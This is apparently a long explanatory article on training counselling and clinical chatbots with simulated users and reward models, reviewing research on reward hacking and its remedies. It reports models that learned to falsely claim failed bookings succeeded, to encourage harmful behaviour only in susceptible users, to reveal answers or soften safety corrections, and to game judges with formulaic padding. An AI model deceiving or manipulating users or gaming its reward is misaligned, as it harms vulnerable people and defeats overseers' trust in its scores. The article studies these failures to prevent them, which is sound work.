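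The MIMESIS simulator, which includes difficult behaviours, provides some evidence that practice with awkward users helps. Phan and colleagues compared agents on eight kinds of task, using nine unfamiliar simulators and no real people. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5, and led with every simulator, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its average lead was 3.4 points both with the five general-purpose models and with the four purpose-built simulators, so it hadn't just adapted to one style of user. But MIMESIS also learned from a great many human messages, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the difficult behaviours from that of the human data.

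Simulated callers can also be too difficult, as RLVER's stricter user was. It seems sensible to start with a mixture of easy and resistant callers and add more resistant ones as the counsellor improves. A caller who refuses every plan is as unrealistic as one who accepts every plan, so simulated callers should be no more resistant than real callers are.

### Manipulation that also works on people

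All these remedies are meant for behavior that works only on the simulator. The model can also learn forms of manipulation that work on people. Making the simulated callers more realistic doesn't prevent this, because some real callers are easy to manipulate.

In the classic demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B and several other models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Admitting the failure annoyed them, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. The models had gone through safety training and behaved well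 at first, but developed these habits within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

The researchers then made some of the therapy users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while it advised everyone else properly. The descriptions didn't have to call the susceptible users gullible, because other differences worked as well.

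An average can easily hide behaviour like this. If a group makes 2% of all calls, a random sample of 40 calls has a 45% chance of including none from that group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed little or no change in the manipulative models.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, which the filter was less able to detect.

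The researchers prompted the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would do so. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and the 2% result supports this. The conversations also contained only one or two replies from the model. In trials with up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm. Better training methods may since have reduced this instability enough to remove that limit.

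Later work tested whether what a model learns from simulated users also persuades real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with eight billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, reinforcing whichever of two versions a simulated audience preferred. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. When people compared product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training, they chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience.

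The evidence that deception caused the gain is much weaker. In that model, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou correctly report this as a 14% increase, but about three more misleading pitches per thousand can't explain a 6-point advantage with buyers. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

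A direct remedy is to penalize the model for leaving the user with false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) tests this in simulated conversations, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each of the seller's replies, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house. Deception is measured by how far those beliefs are from the truth, so the measure also detects a seller who misleads through omissions and hints without stating anything false. It agreed with human judgments of deception better than four existing measures did. Training with a reward based on it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

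This remedy needs a record of the truth, so it suits bookings and refunds better than counselling. The drinking line could use it to check factual matters, such as whether the caller now believes coffee will make it safe for him to drive, but not to check whether a plan is really the caller's own.

The drinking line is partly protected because its reward comes from a judge that checks the protocol, not from the caller's satisfaction. But the last item still depends on the caller agreeing to a plan, and a counsellor can get agreement by pressuring someone who finds it hard to refuse. Williams and colleagues compared their model's replies to users who were almost identical except for how easily others could influence them. The team could do the same with pairs of callers who have the same drinking problem, one used to making his own decisions and the other dependent on the counsellor's approval.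 If the counsellor explores options with the first but presses a plan on the second, it has learned to pressure callers who are easily influenced.

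## How a model comes to exploit its reward model

Even if the drinking line's simulated callers behaved exactly like real ones, its reward model could still give high scores to poor counselling. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the conversations, or while making them worse.

Scarce expert data makes a model more likely to exploit its reward model. Suppose the team fitted a preference model to its 120 calls, in which the counsellor's replies ran from 20 to 120 words and longer replies usually scored higher. "Longer is better" and "longer is better up to about 120 words" fit those calls equally well. If the reward model learns the first rule, training will favour replies of 150 words, then 200, then 400, although no expert has scored a call with replies that long.

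Testing the reward model on held-out calls from the same four chatbots wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those calls also have replies of ordinary length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also explains reward hacking as a move into regions where labels are scarce, and warns that high accuracy on held-out preferences can hide systematic failures. The accidental rule can also be odder than one about length. In one example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to replies that contained apologies.

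### The real score rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so a large reward model played the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and checked its replies with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which stood for real quality, rose, peaked and fell. This formula fitted the second curve well:

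real score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The drift *d* measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the starting model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as drift grows. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the real score peaks at 1.36 at a drift of 2.7, then falls to 1.23 at a drift of 4 and to zero at 7.4. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the starting model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful at greater drift.

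Random errors alone wouldn't make the real score fall. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, the real score still rises, but more slowly. With a reliability of 0.5, it would rise 1 point for every 2 points gained in the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any that the reward model learned from.

They also found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which matters for small teams. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many different ones helped substantially. These were GPT-3 models, and newer pretrained models may well need fewer.

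Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of real quality. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimization in those experiments and may have made it worse.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support:

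achievable gain ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence, so it corresponds to *d*². The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, extra drift soon stops bringing real improvement and only gives the model more opportunity to exploit errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best real score followed the predicted curve closely, and each tenfold increase in data raised it slightly less than the one before.

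In the proof, the limit depends on how many different responses the comparisons cover, so the drinking line's 7,140 pairs count for no more than 120 calls. But the theory assumes the quality of each response is unrelated to the quality of the others, whereas a real reward model can generalize between similar calls. The experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a model. The result gives a small team a good reason to stop early, but not the number of updates to stop after.

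### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the health company Sword Health, describes a situation unusually close to the drinking line's. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply in a conversation. The reward came from a Bradley-Terry preference model fitted to about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The model still learned to exploit the reward, even though this is far more expert data than most teams have.

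The researchers trained the model for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 conversations per step. To measure real quality, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. When they trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

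The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also grew longer, asked several questions at once, restated at length what the person had just said, and ended by offering a choice of two options. When one person reported that irritation "kinda took over", the trained model responded with a long recap, a reminder of a family brunch that morning, three suggested exercises and a closing question. The model trained with penalties asked a short question about what it had looked like when the irritation took over.

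None of these habits is bad in a single reply, and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer the one that opens with "Okay". The opening becomes a problem when most replies use it, which psychologists can't see by comparing two replies.

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups, with their reward scores and a label showing which scored above their group's average.
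2. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring replies and describes each as a behaviour that a judge could recognise in a single reply. A flaw has to appear in at least two groups.
3. A second check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty then joins the list of active ones, called the buffer.
4. A smaller, faster model checks every new training reply against the whole buffer.
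5. A penalty leaves the buffer once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The penalty writer works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. The reward for a reply becomes:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of active penalties triggered

The researchers set λ to 0.5, so each penalty subtracts 0.5 from a reply's score. Suppose a wordy reply that opens with "Okay" and asks two questions scores 1.3, and a plain reply scores 0.8. The wordy reply triggers two penalties and drops to 0.3, so training now reinforces the plain one. Because training compares replies within a group, a penalty that applies to all 16 replies has no effect. Habits therefore need to be caught before they appear in every reply.

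The method produced 20 penalties over the run. Common habits became rarer without disappearing, so their penalties stayed active to the end. By then, over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 behaviours, with more than four per reply on average. The model trained with penalties averaged fewer than two.

The language model that wrote the penalties, GLM 5.2, also played the patients and rated the conversations in the main test. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations.

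| Rating model | Reward model only: peak | Reward model only: final | With penalties: peak | With penalties: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

The agreement makes it unlikely that GLM 5.2 was simply rewarding its own preferences. But about half of the improvement late in training came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, almost exactly what the penalties target. Clinical accuracy rose much less, from 3.54 to 3.73.

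The researchers also tested two other possible remedies. The first was to train on longer conversations, in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. They thought the reward model might give a fourth "Okay" a lower score when the conversation included the previous three. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. The reward was the average of the old reward model's scores for each reply, so a habit that raised every reply's score also raised the average. Some of the same habits returned, including stacked questions.

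The second was to retrain the reward model on the habits they had found. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each with a preferred reply that triggered no penalties and a rejected reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one. The reward model's accuracy on test preferences went from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new run exploited it too. Most of the habits in that run were new, such as closing a conversation with a curt "Night.", but stacked questions and long restatements appeared again.

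That experiment doesn't show that fresh expert labels would fail, because no psychologist compared the new pairs. The preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model, so its other mistakes probably carried over into the new data.

The evidence has other limits. The reward model and the training conversations are private, so nobody else can repeat the counselling experiment. No real patient talked to either model, and each result comes from one training run. Three of the five authors also helped create MindEval. No run used a fixed list of penalties, so the benefit of updating the list is unknown. The basic finding is more believable because a similar pattern appeared in creative writing with a public reward model, where almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic" when there were no penalties.

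A team with a protocol would also need to check the 20 penalties against it. One penalizes softening a question with a phrase like "if you're up for it", which is close to how the drinking line's counsellor should ask permission before giving advice. Two others concern long restatements, and restating the caller's point is one of the five items. The penalties took effect automatically, so a clinician should approve each one before it is used.

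### Tricks that work on prompted judges

Developers who prompt a judge instead of fitting a preference model have similar problems. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang et al., 2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through ward rounds. When an early version of the reward emphasized whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor told the students the diagnosis. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or withheld its correction of a student whose reasoning would have endangered the patient.

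They responded by scoring teaching and clinical safety separately and adding a veto. A negative score for safety or for the required format set the whole reward to −15. The veto applied to 8% to 12% of early attempts and to fewer than 2% of later ones. Since the judge decides when to apply the veto, the drop shows that the tutor made fewer mistakes that the judge could detect. The tutor may also have learned to make mistakes that the judge can't detect.

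In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with what the person actually said. The model learned to write very long replies, reaffirm things needlessly, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several possible answers in parentheses so that one might match. Filters and a length measure stopped some of these tricks but led to others.

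The judge's score rose throughout training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before replying. But when two annotators compared 100 of its replies with the real ones, it won none of the comparisons, while the untrained model had won 36.5%.

The checks on the judge before training had looked acceptable. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on the two criteria in the reward, and the small judge correlated above 0.5 with Claude. But those correlations don't guarantee that the small judge agreed with people at all. The tricks worked less well on Claude, but it was too expensive to use in training.

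A stronger judge reduces this exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical items, and the strong judge on 92%. Among items the judge had newly credited since the last check, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The judges' agreement with the panel differed by only 9 points before training, but the gap in their errors was much larger once training rewarded answers that exploited those errors.

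Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They passed a two-part item when only one part was present, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. On the drinking line, for example, a judge might accept a passing mention of driving as a question about safety. TherapyGym's keyword test wouldn't catch such mistakes because its tricks are chosen in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a more demanding test, in which they plant known biases in a judge and record when training starts to exploit them.

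### Written rubrics against preference models

Baldo and colleagues defend preference models by arguing that a rubric (a written scoring guide) rewards only what its writers thought to include. The results from Mahmoud and colleagues support this criticism. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers became more complete (up 1.07 points) but less accurate (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91).

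About 90% of the weight in those rubrics was on items that reward an answer for containing something. It is easy to list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it can be bloated, off the point or subtly false. All five of the drinking line's adherence items do the same, so a counsellor could meet them all and still sound as if they were reading a form aloud.

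*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how developers combine rubric items into a single score. Its medical models were trained on a weighted sum of the items, so an answer could make up for missing the main decision by including easy extras. The score for rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score for appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, one trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

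Length wasn't the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't change appropriateness. Grouping the items so that an answer earned credit only for a complete group, and adding a condition that cancels each group's credit, raised appropriateness to 36.8, but more than half of the loss remained. Both explanations are probably right, in that adding up the items lets a model trade important ones for easy ones and the rubric also leaves things out.

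Preference models can learn criteria that nobody wrote down, but they also pick up accidental patterns, such as apologies or "Okay", that a single score doesn't reveal. With a rubric, a team can look for weak points before training by editing existing answers and checking how the score changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The drinking line could test its rubric the same way by editing its own calls, such as by replacing a careful safety question with a throwaway remark about driving. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly repairs faults in rubrics before training.

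None of these studies builds both kinds of reward from the same expert scores, so we can't tell from them which is better in general. For a protocol, starting with a judge that scores written items, as suggested earlier for the drinking line, also lets experts see which step a model is faking.

### Slowing, stopping and correcting the model

The simplest remedy is a penalty on drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the real score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger drift penalty restored appropriateness only once the model had stopped learning. A limit on drift is still sensible for a team with only 120 scored calls, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

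Using several reward models, and trusting a score only when they agree, makes it harder to exploit the errors of any one. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. But reward models fitted to the same 120 calls would probably share errors, and the matching mistakes of the weak and strong judges suggest that judges share some too. Judges from different model families are better than several copies of one model, but each extra judge adds to the cost of every rollout.

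*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gets some of the same benefit with a single judge by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each step, so a trick that works on one item doesn't raise the reward every time. With the full rubric, a stronger judge's score for the paper's largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's score kept rising. Ignoring half of the items raised the late average to 30.1%. The drinking line's rubric has only five items, so it couldn't drop many without losing the protocol, and dropping the safety item would teach the model that it can sometimes skip the safety question.

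Stopping training at the peak would have done better than dropout did late in training. It would also have achieved about three quarters of the gain from penalties in the counselling study. GLM 5.2 scored the model trained without penalties 3.69 at its peak and 3.37 at the end, compared with 3.80 for the final model with penalties. As with the held-out caller, choosing the peak slightly inflates its score. The drinking line could have a second judge, from another model family and much stronger than the first, score a sample of calls every 20 updates.

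Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write answers, and calculated how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training score gave no sign of a problem. The method can't detect faults in the rubric, and it doesn't suit a preference model, which has no rubric to put in the prompt.

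Fresh expert scores on the model's current conversations deal with the cause more directly, because they cover the kinds of conversation that training has moved the model towards. Gao and colleagues predict from their formula that fitting a new reward model in each of *k* equal rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the real score. In the earlier example, a drift of 4 in one round gave a real score of 1.23, and splitting it into two rounds would give 2.61. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. A small team probably can't afford to make them that good.

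The drinking line has only 20 expert readings set aside for training, which are too few to refit anything but enough to spot a widespread habit. Each call has five counsellor replies, so a habit that appears in 60% of replies would turn up about three times per call. The team should spread the readings over the run, with perhaps five calls at each of four points, and correct the judge's instructions or add a penalty when the experts object. So few readings could easily miss rarer faults, so some should go to the highest-scoring calls, where a trick that fools the judge is most likely to show up.

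## Testing the trained model with people

Once the drinking line's counsellor has finished training and scores well, the team has to find out whether it would help real callers. The table lists the possible tests by the strength of their evidence, starting with the weakest and cheapest.

| Test | What it replaces | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge scores the same calls | The training judge | The two judges may share a fault |
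| Another simulated caller | The training caller | Both callers may be too easy in the same way |
| Experts score simulated calls blind | The judge, with people | The model may only be good with simulated callers |
| Experts play callers and other experts score | Both the caller and the judge, with people | The actors follow a script and have nothing at stake |
| Real callers | The actors | Callers may like a call that doesn't help them |
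| Outcomes weeks later | The protocol, as the measure of success | The test needs many callers and a long wait |

Later tests don't make earlier ones unnecessary. Even with real callers, experts still have to check whether the counsellor skipped a step.

A blind scoring panel can be small. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a medical model with reinforcement learning, had two licensed physicians choose between anonymized conversations about the same case. TherapyGym's clinicians also scored blind, but they scored only conversations with simulated patients.

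People who play users can also distort a test by giving the model too much help, which inflates its results. In *UserRL* (2025), five doctoral students in computer science replaced the simulated user in two game-like tasks. The models tended to do better with the students, who sometimes gave subtle hints even though they had been told not to leak answers.

### Swapping one part at a time

When a gain shrinks in a harder test, the team needs to know which part of the training caused the problem. It can find out by changing one part and keeping the rest the same. Suppose the drinking line gets these average scores:

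| Caller | Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training caller | Training judge | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Training caller | Another judge | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Another caller | Training judge | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The counsellor keeps most of its gain with a different judge but loses most of it with a different caller. This suggests the problem is in the simulator, and that the counsellor has probably learned something that works only on the training caller. If the gain had been 0.10 with another judge and 0.35 with another caller, the judge would be the likelier problem. Changing both at once would also have shown a small gain, but the team wouldn't have known whether to fix the judge or the simulator.

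Changing the judge takes little work because the new judge can score existing transcripts, but changing the caller requires new calls. With 100 calls for each combination of model and caller, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the scores, the margin of error on the fall from 0.40 to 0.10 is about 0.12, so chance can't explain the fall.

A broken second caller could, however, explain the trained model's low score. If the caller answers every question with "I don't know", even good counselling won't score well. The team can check this by pairing the second caller with the strong model that was given worked examples in its prompt to produce some of the original 120 calls. If that model scores about as well with the second caller as with the first, the second caller responds to good counselling, and the trained model's low score needs another explanation.

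A gain that remains after both changes still needs to be tested with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, an assistant kept more than half of its gain with an unfamiliar simulator, but people saw no improvement.

### Training a model for psychiatric interviews

Google DeepMind's October 2026 study of psychiatric intake goes further up this list than most similar work and includes a real version of the part-swapping test. In an intake interview, a psychiatrist takes a new patient's history, lists the possible diagnoses and drafts a plan. Schmidgall and colleagues trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, to do this by text. They compared it with the same model before training and gave both versions the same detailed instructions and tools, so a poor starting prompt, which may have exaggerated TherapyGym's gains, can't explain the difference between them.

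An automated pipeline generated the training patients. It drew a condition according to how common it is, then the patient's age, background, personality and willingness to write long replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned these into a full case with a history, a correct diagnosis and a recommended treatment. Of 50,000 requested scenarios, 48,243 passed automatic checks, including a check that the patient's opening statement revealed no hidden facts.

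No clinician individually checked the diagnoses and treatments in these scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the cases and judged the interviews, so it could put an error about a drug into a case and then reward the trained model for making the same error.

Gemini 3 Flash played the patients and tracked two hidden variables for each, mood (such as anxious, frustrated or optimistic) and reliability (such as truthful, withholding or downplaying). Both started at random, so the interviewer model couldn't learn one fixed approach. After each message from the interviewer, Gemini assessed the interviewer's behavior and updated both variables in one call, then wrote the patient's reply in a second. The same question about drinking could therefore get an honest answer from a patient who felt understood and an evasive one from a patient who felt interrogated.

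At the end of an interview, the judge read the transcript and the documents the model had submitted. The reward was:

reward = 3 × clinical score − largest critical penalty − largest adversarial penalty − system errors

The result could not go above 3 or below −6.

- The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, management, communication, history-taking and documentation. Diagnosis and management make up about half of it, so a model can't do well on sympathy alone.
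- The critical penalties are 3.0 for a treatment that is unsafe for this patient, and 2.0 each for inventing facts, giving out the treatment plan too early, and settling on a diagnosis too early.
- The adversarial penalties are 2.0 for missing a warning sign of acute harm or going along with an inappropriate request, and 1.5 for missing a critical question or underestimating the urgency.
- System errors include 0.5 for each badly formed action and 0.5 for failing to end the interview. A length penalty rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40 and stays there.

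Suppose an interview has a clinical score of 0.8, which is worth 2.4. If the model also invents a fact and recommends a dangerous drug, only the larger penalty counts, and the reward is −0.6. This way, a mistake that triggers several penalties is punished only once. The drawback is that once the model has recommended the dangerous drug, inventing facts adds no further penalty.

These penalties are much larger, relative to the rest of the score, than the ones Huang and colleagues thought had made TherapyGym's training unstable. A single 2.0 penalty cancels two thirds of a perfect clinical score.

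The training algorithm was GRPO. Of the training cases, 48% were psychiatric. Another 35% were ordinary medical consultations, included so that the model wouldn't forget the general medicine it needs to recognize, for example, an overactive thyroid that looks like anxiety. The rest were history-taking exercises (15%) and adversarial cases (2%).

### The trial with psychiatrists

The test cases got much more scrutiny than the training cases. Clinicians designed the specifications, and three psychiatrists from a panel of 54 reviewed each finished scenario. Of 128 candidates, 127 passed, many after revision.

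In one example, the interviewer talks to a 27-year-old programmer who has sent his company's executives grandiose emails and whose employer wants a psychiatric clearance before he returns to work. If asked directly, he says that he sleeps an hour or two a night and trades shares at 3 a.m. He has also been taking a high dose of a steroid for asthma for two weeks, which made him manic. He mentions the steroid only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for asking. An interviewer who doesn't learn about the steroid will probably diagnose bipolar disorder. Lithium, a standard treatment for that disorder, could build up to toxic levels if he took it with his blood pressure tablets.

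Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play the patients in 60 of the 127 scenarios. The same psychiatrist played each patient twice, once with each model, in random order and 48 hours apart. Their role sheets listed what to say freely, what to say if asked, and what to reveal only once the interviewer had earned their trust. The researchers used psychiatrists instead of actors because deciding whether a question warranted an answer took clinical judgement, and instead of real patients to avoid exposing patients to an untested system.

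A separate group of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts. They didn't know which model had conducted an interview, or that the transcripts came in pairs. The trained model got the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7% (95% interval 64.0% to 86.6%).

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
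| Comprehensive and appropriate tests | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| At least one inappropriate treatment | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| At least one invented clinical detail | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The improvements in the first four rows are statistically significant, but those in the last two could be due to chance. On the skills scale, 3 means satisfactory and 4 means favourable, so training raised the model from unfavourable to barely satisfactory.

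The model improved most at taking a history. Its rating for asking about past illnesses rose by 1.21 points, while its rating for fostering a relationship rose by only 0.20, which could be chance. The psychiatrists who played the patients reported that it completed 82.0% of the steps on a checklist of communication behaviours, up from 65.2%. But their ratings on a general questionnaire about the doctor rose only from 2.79 to 3.01 out of 5, which could also be chance. The evidence that training made the model more thorough is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made patients more comfortable.

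### One gain measured in three settings

The researchers then measured the same improvement in three ways. The training judge scored simulated interviews on the 60 scenarios, the same judge scored the interviews with psychiatrists, and psychiatrists scored those interviews.

They reported a standardized gain, which is the average difference between the two models on the same scenario, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. They also calculated each scenario's gain separately and checked whether the model improved most on the same scenarios in each setting. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the scenarios by gain gave the same order in each setting, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

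| Patient | Scorer | Standardized gain | Correlation with the psychiatrists' per-scenario gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Judge | 2.11 | 0.09 |
| Psychiatrist | Judge | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | |

A standardized gain falls when the scores get noisier, so the first numeric column does not by itself show that two thirds of the gain was an illusion. Different psychiatrists scored the two transcripts in each pair, so one strict or lenient reader could change the difference a lot. If the average gain stayed the same and the noise doubled the standard deviation, a standardized gain of 1.4 would become 0.7.

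The unstandardized gains are easier to interpret. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the gain was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists playing the patients, so changing only the patient side reduced it by about 38%. The psychiatrists' skills ratings rose by 0.73 points, or 18% of the rating scale's range. This is close to the judge's 21%, although the two scales cover different items. So the simulator probably accounts for more of the lost gain than the judge does.

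The low correlation of 0.09 also comes partly from noise. Each model had only one interview per scenario with a psychiatrist, and a second interview might have gone differently. Even among simulated interviews, the gains in one run correlated at only 0.41 with those in the other runs. But when the judge stayed the same and only the patient changed, the correlation was still 0.14. A team couldn't use these simulations to find out which patients the model serves well.

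The judge and the psychiatrists also disagreed about which interviews were better. The judge preferred the trained model in 55 pairs and the psychiatrists in 46. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.14), although the judge's five votes for the untrained model were all near-ties. The judge preferred the trained model in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists preferred the untrained one, so if the team had used this judge to look for cases where training made the interview worse, they would have missed every case the psychiatrists found.

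Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models and expose their weaknesses, but can't measure how much better one model is or on which cases. Their evidence for these limits is stronger than their evidence for the uses. They compared only two models, and the difference between them was large. It is much harder to say whether the simulation could correctly rank two versions from neighbouring points in training, as a team must do to decide when to stop training.

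### Sixteen turns or sixty

The trained model took a median of 16 turns to interview a simulated patient and 60 to interview a psychiatrist playing one. A quarter of the interviews with psychiatrists lasted more than 100 turns, and the longest took 165. The untrained model took a median of 8 turns in both cases.

The trial had no limit on length, but the trained model had little preparation for such long conversations. In training, the length penalty reached its maximum at 40 turns, so an interview as long as the typical one with a psychiatrist would have lost a full point.

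The untrained model's interviews with simulated patients and with psychiatrists were about equally long, but the judge scored the simulated ones 0.10 higher. The simulated patients may have revealed more in each reply, since their prompt contained the whole case, including the correct diagnosis. The researchers can't confirm this, because the psychiatrists also used a different chat interface, which may have affected interview length.

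A 60-turn interview could be a serious problem in practice. The psychiatrists had a reason to keep going because they were taking part in a study, but a distressed person typing on a phone might well give up. The length also weakens the blinding, because a psychiatrist who answered 8 questions from one model and 60 from the other could probably tell them apart, even without knowing which one had been trained.

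Length doesn't seem to explain the psychiatrists' preference. Their per-scenario gains had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of extra turns, which could be chance. The judge's correlation on the same transcripts was 0.41, so the judge may give some credit for length alone.

### Questions the model never asked

The most common failure in the simulated interviews was not asking about a critical topic. The trained model missed at least one in 60.6% of the 127 test scenarios, compared with 96.9% for the untrained model.

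The first figure sounds worse than it is because each scenario has a checklist of 7 to 12 items, and missing any one of them counts. If the model covers each item on a ten-item list with a probability of 91%, independently, it will miss at least one in about 61% of interviews. By the same calculation, the untrained model would cover about 71% of the items. How serious an omission is depends on the item.

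The adversarial test focused on serious problems. Two expert panels agreed on lists of safety risks and of skills for handling difficult conversations, and the researchers built 256 scenarios from these lists. In some scenarios, the patient hides a crisis behind a harmless complaint or presses for a drug that would be dangerous for them.

| Failure in adversarial scenarios | Before training | After training |
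|---|---|---|
| Recommended an unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed a warning sign of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 30.5% | 12.9% |

Training nearly eliminated unsafe recommendations but left 33 cases in which the model didn't send a patient in urgent danger to urgent care. In the most notable of these, the patient had hidden the crisis well, for instance by mentioning access to something lethal in the middle of a routine medical story. These counts come from the judge, so they are less certain than the psychiatrists' ratings.

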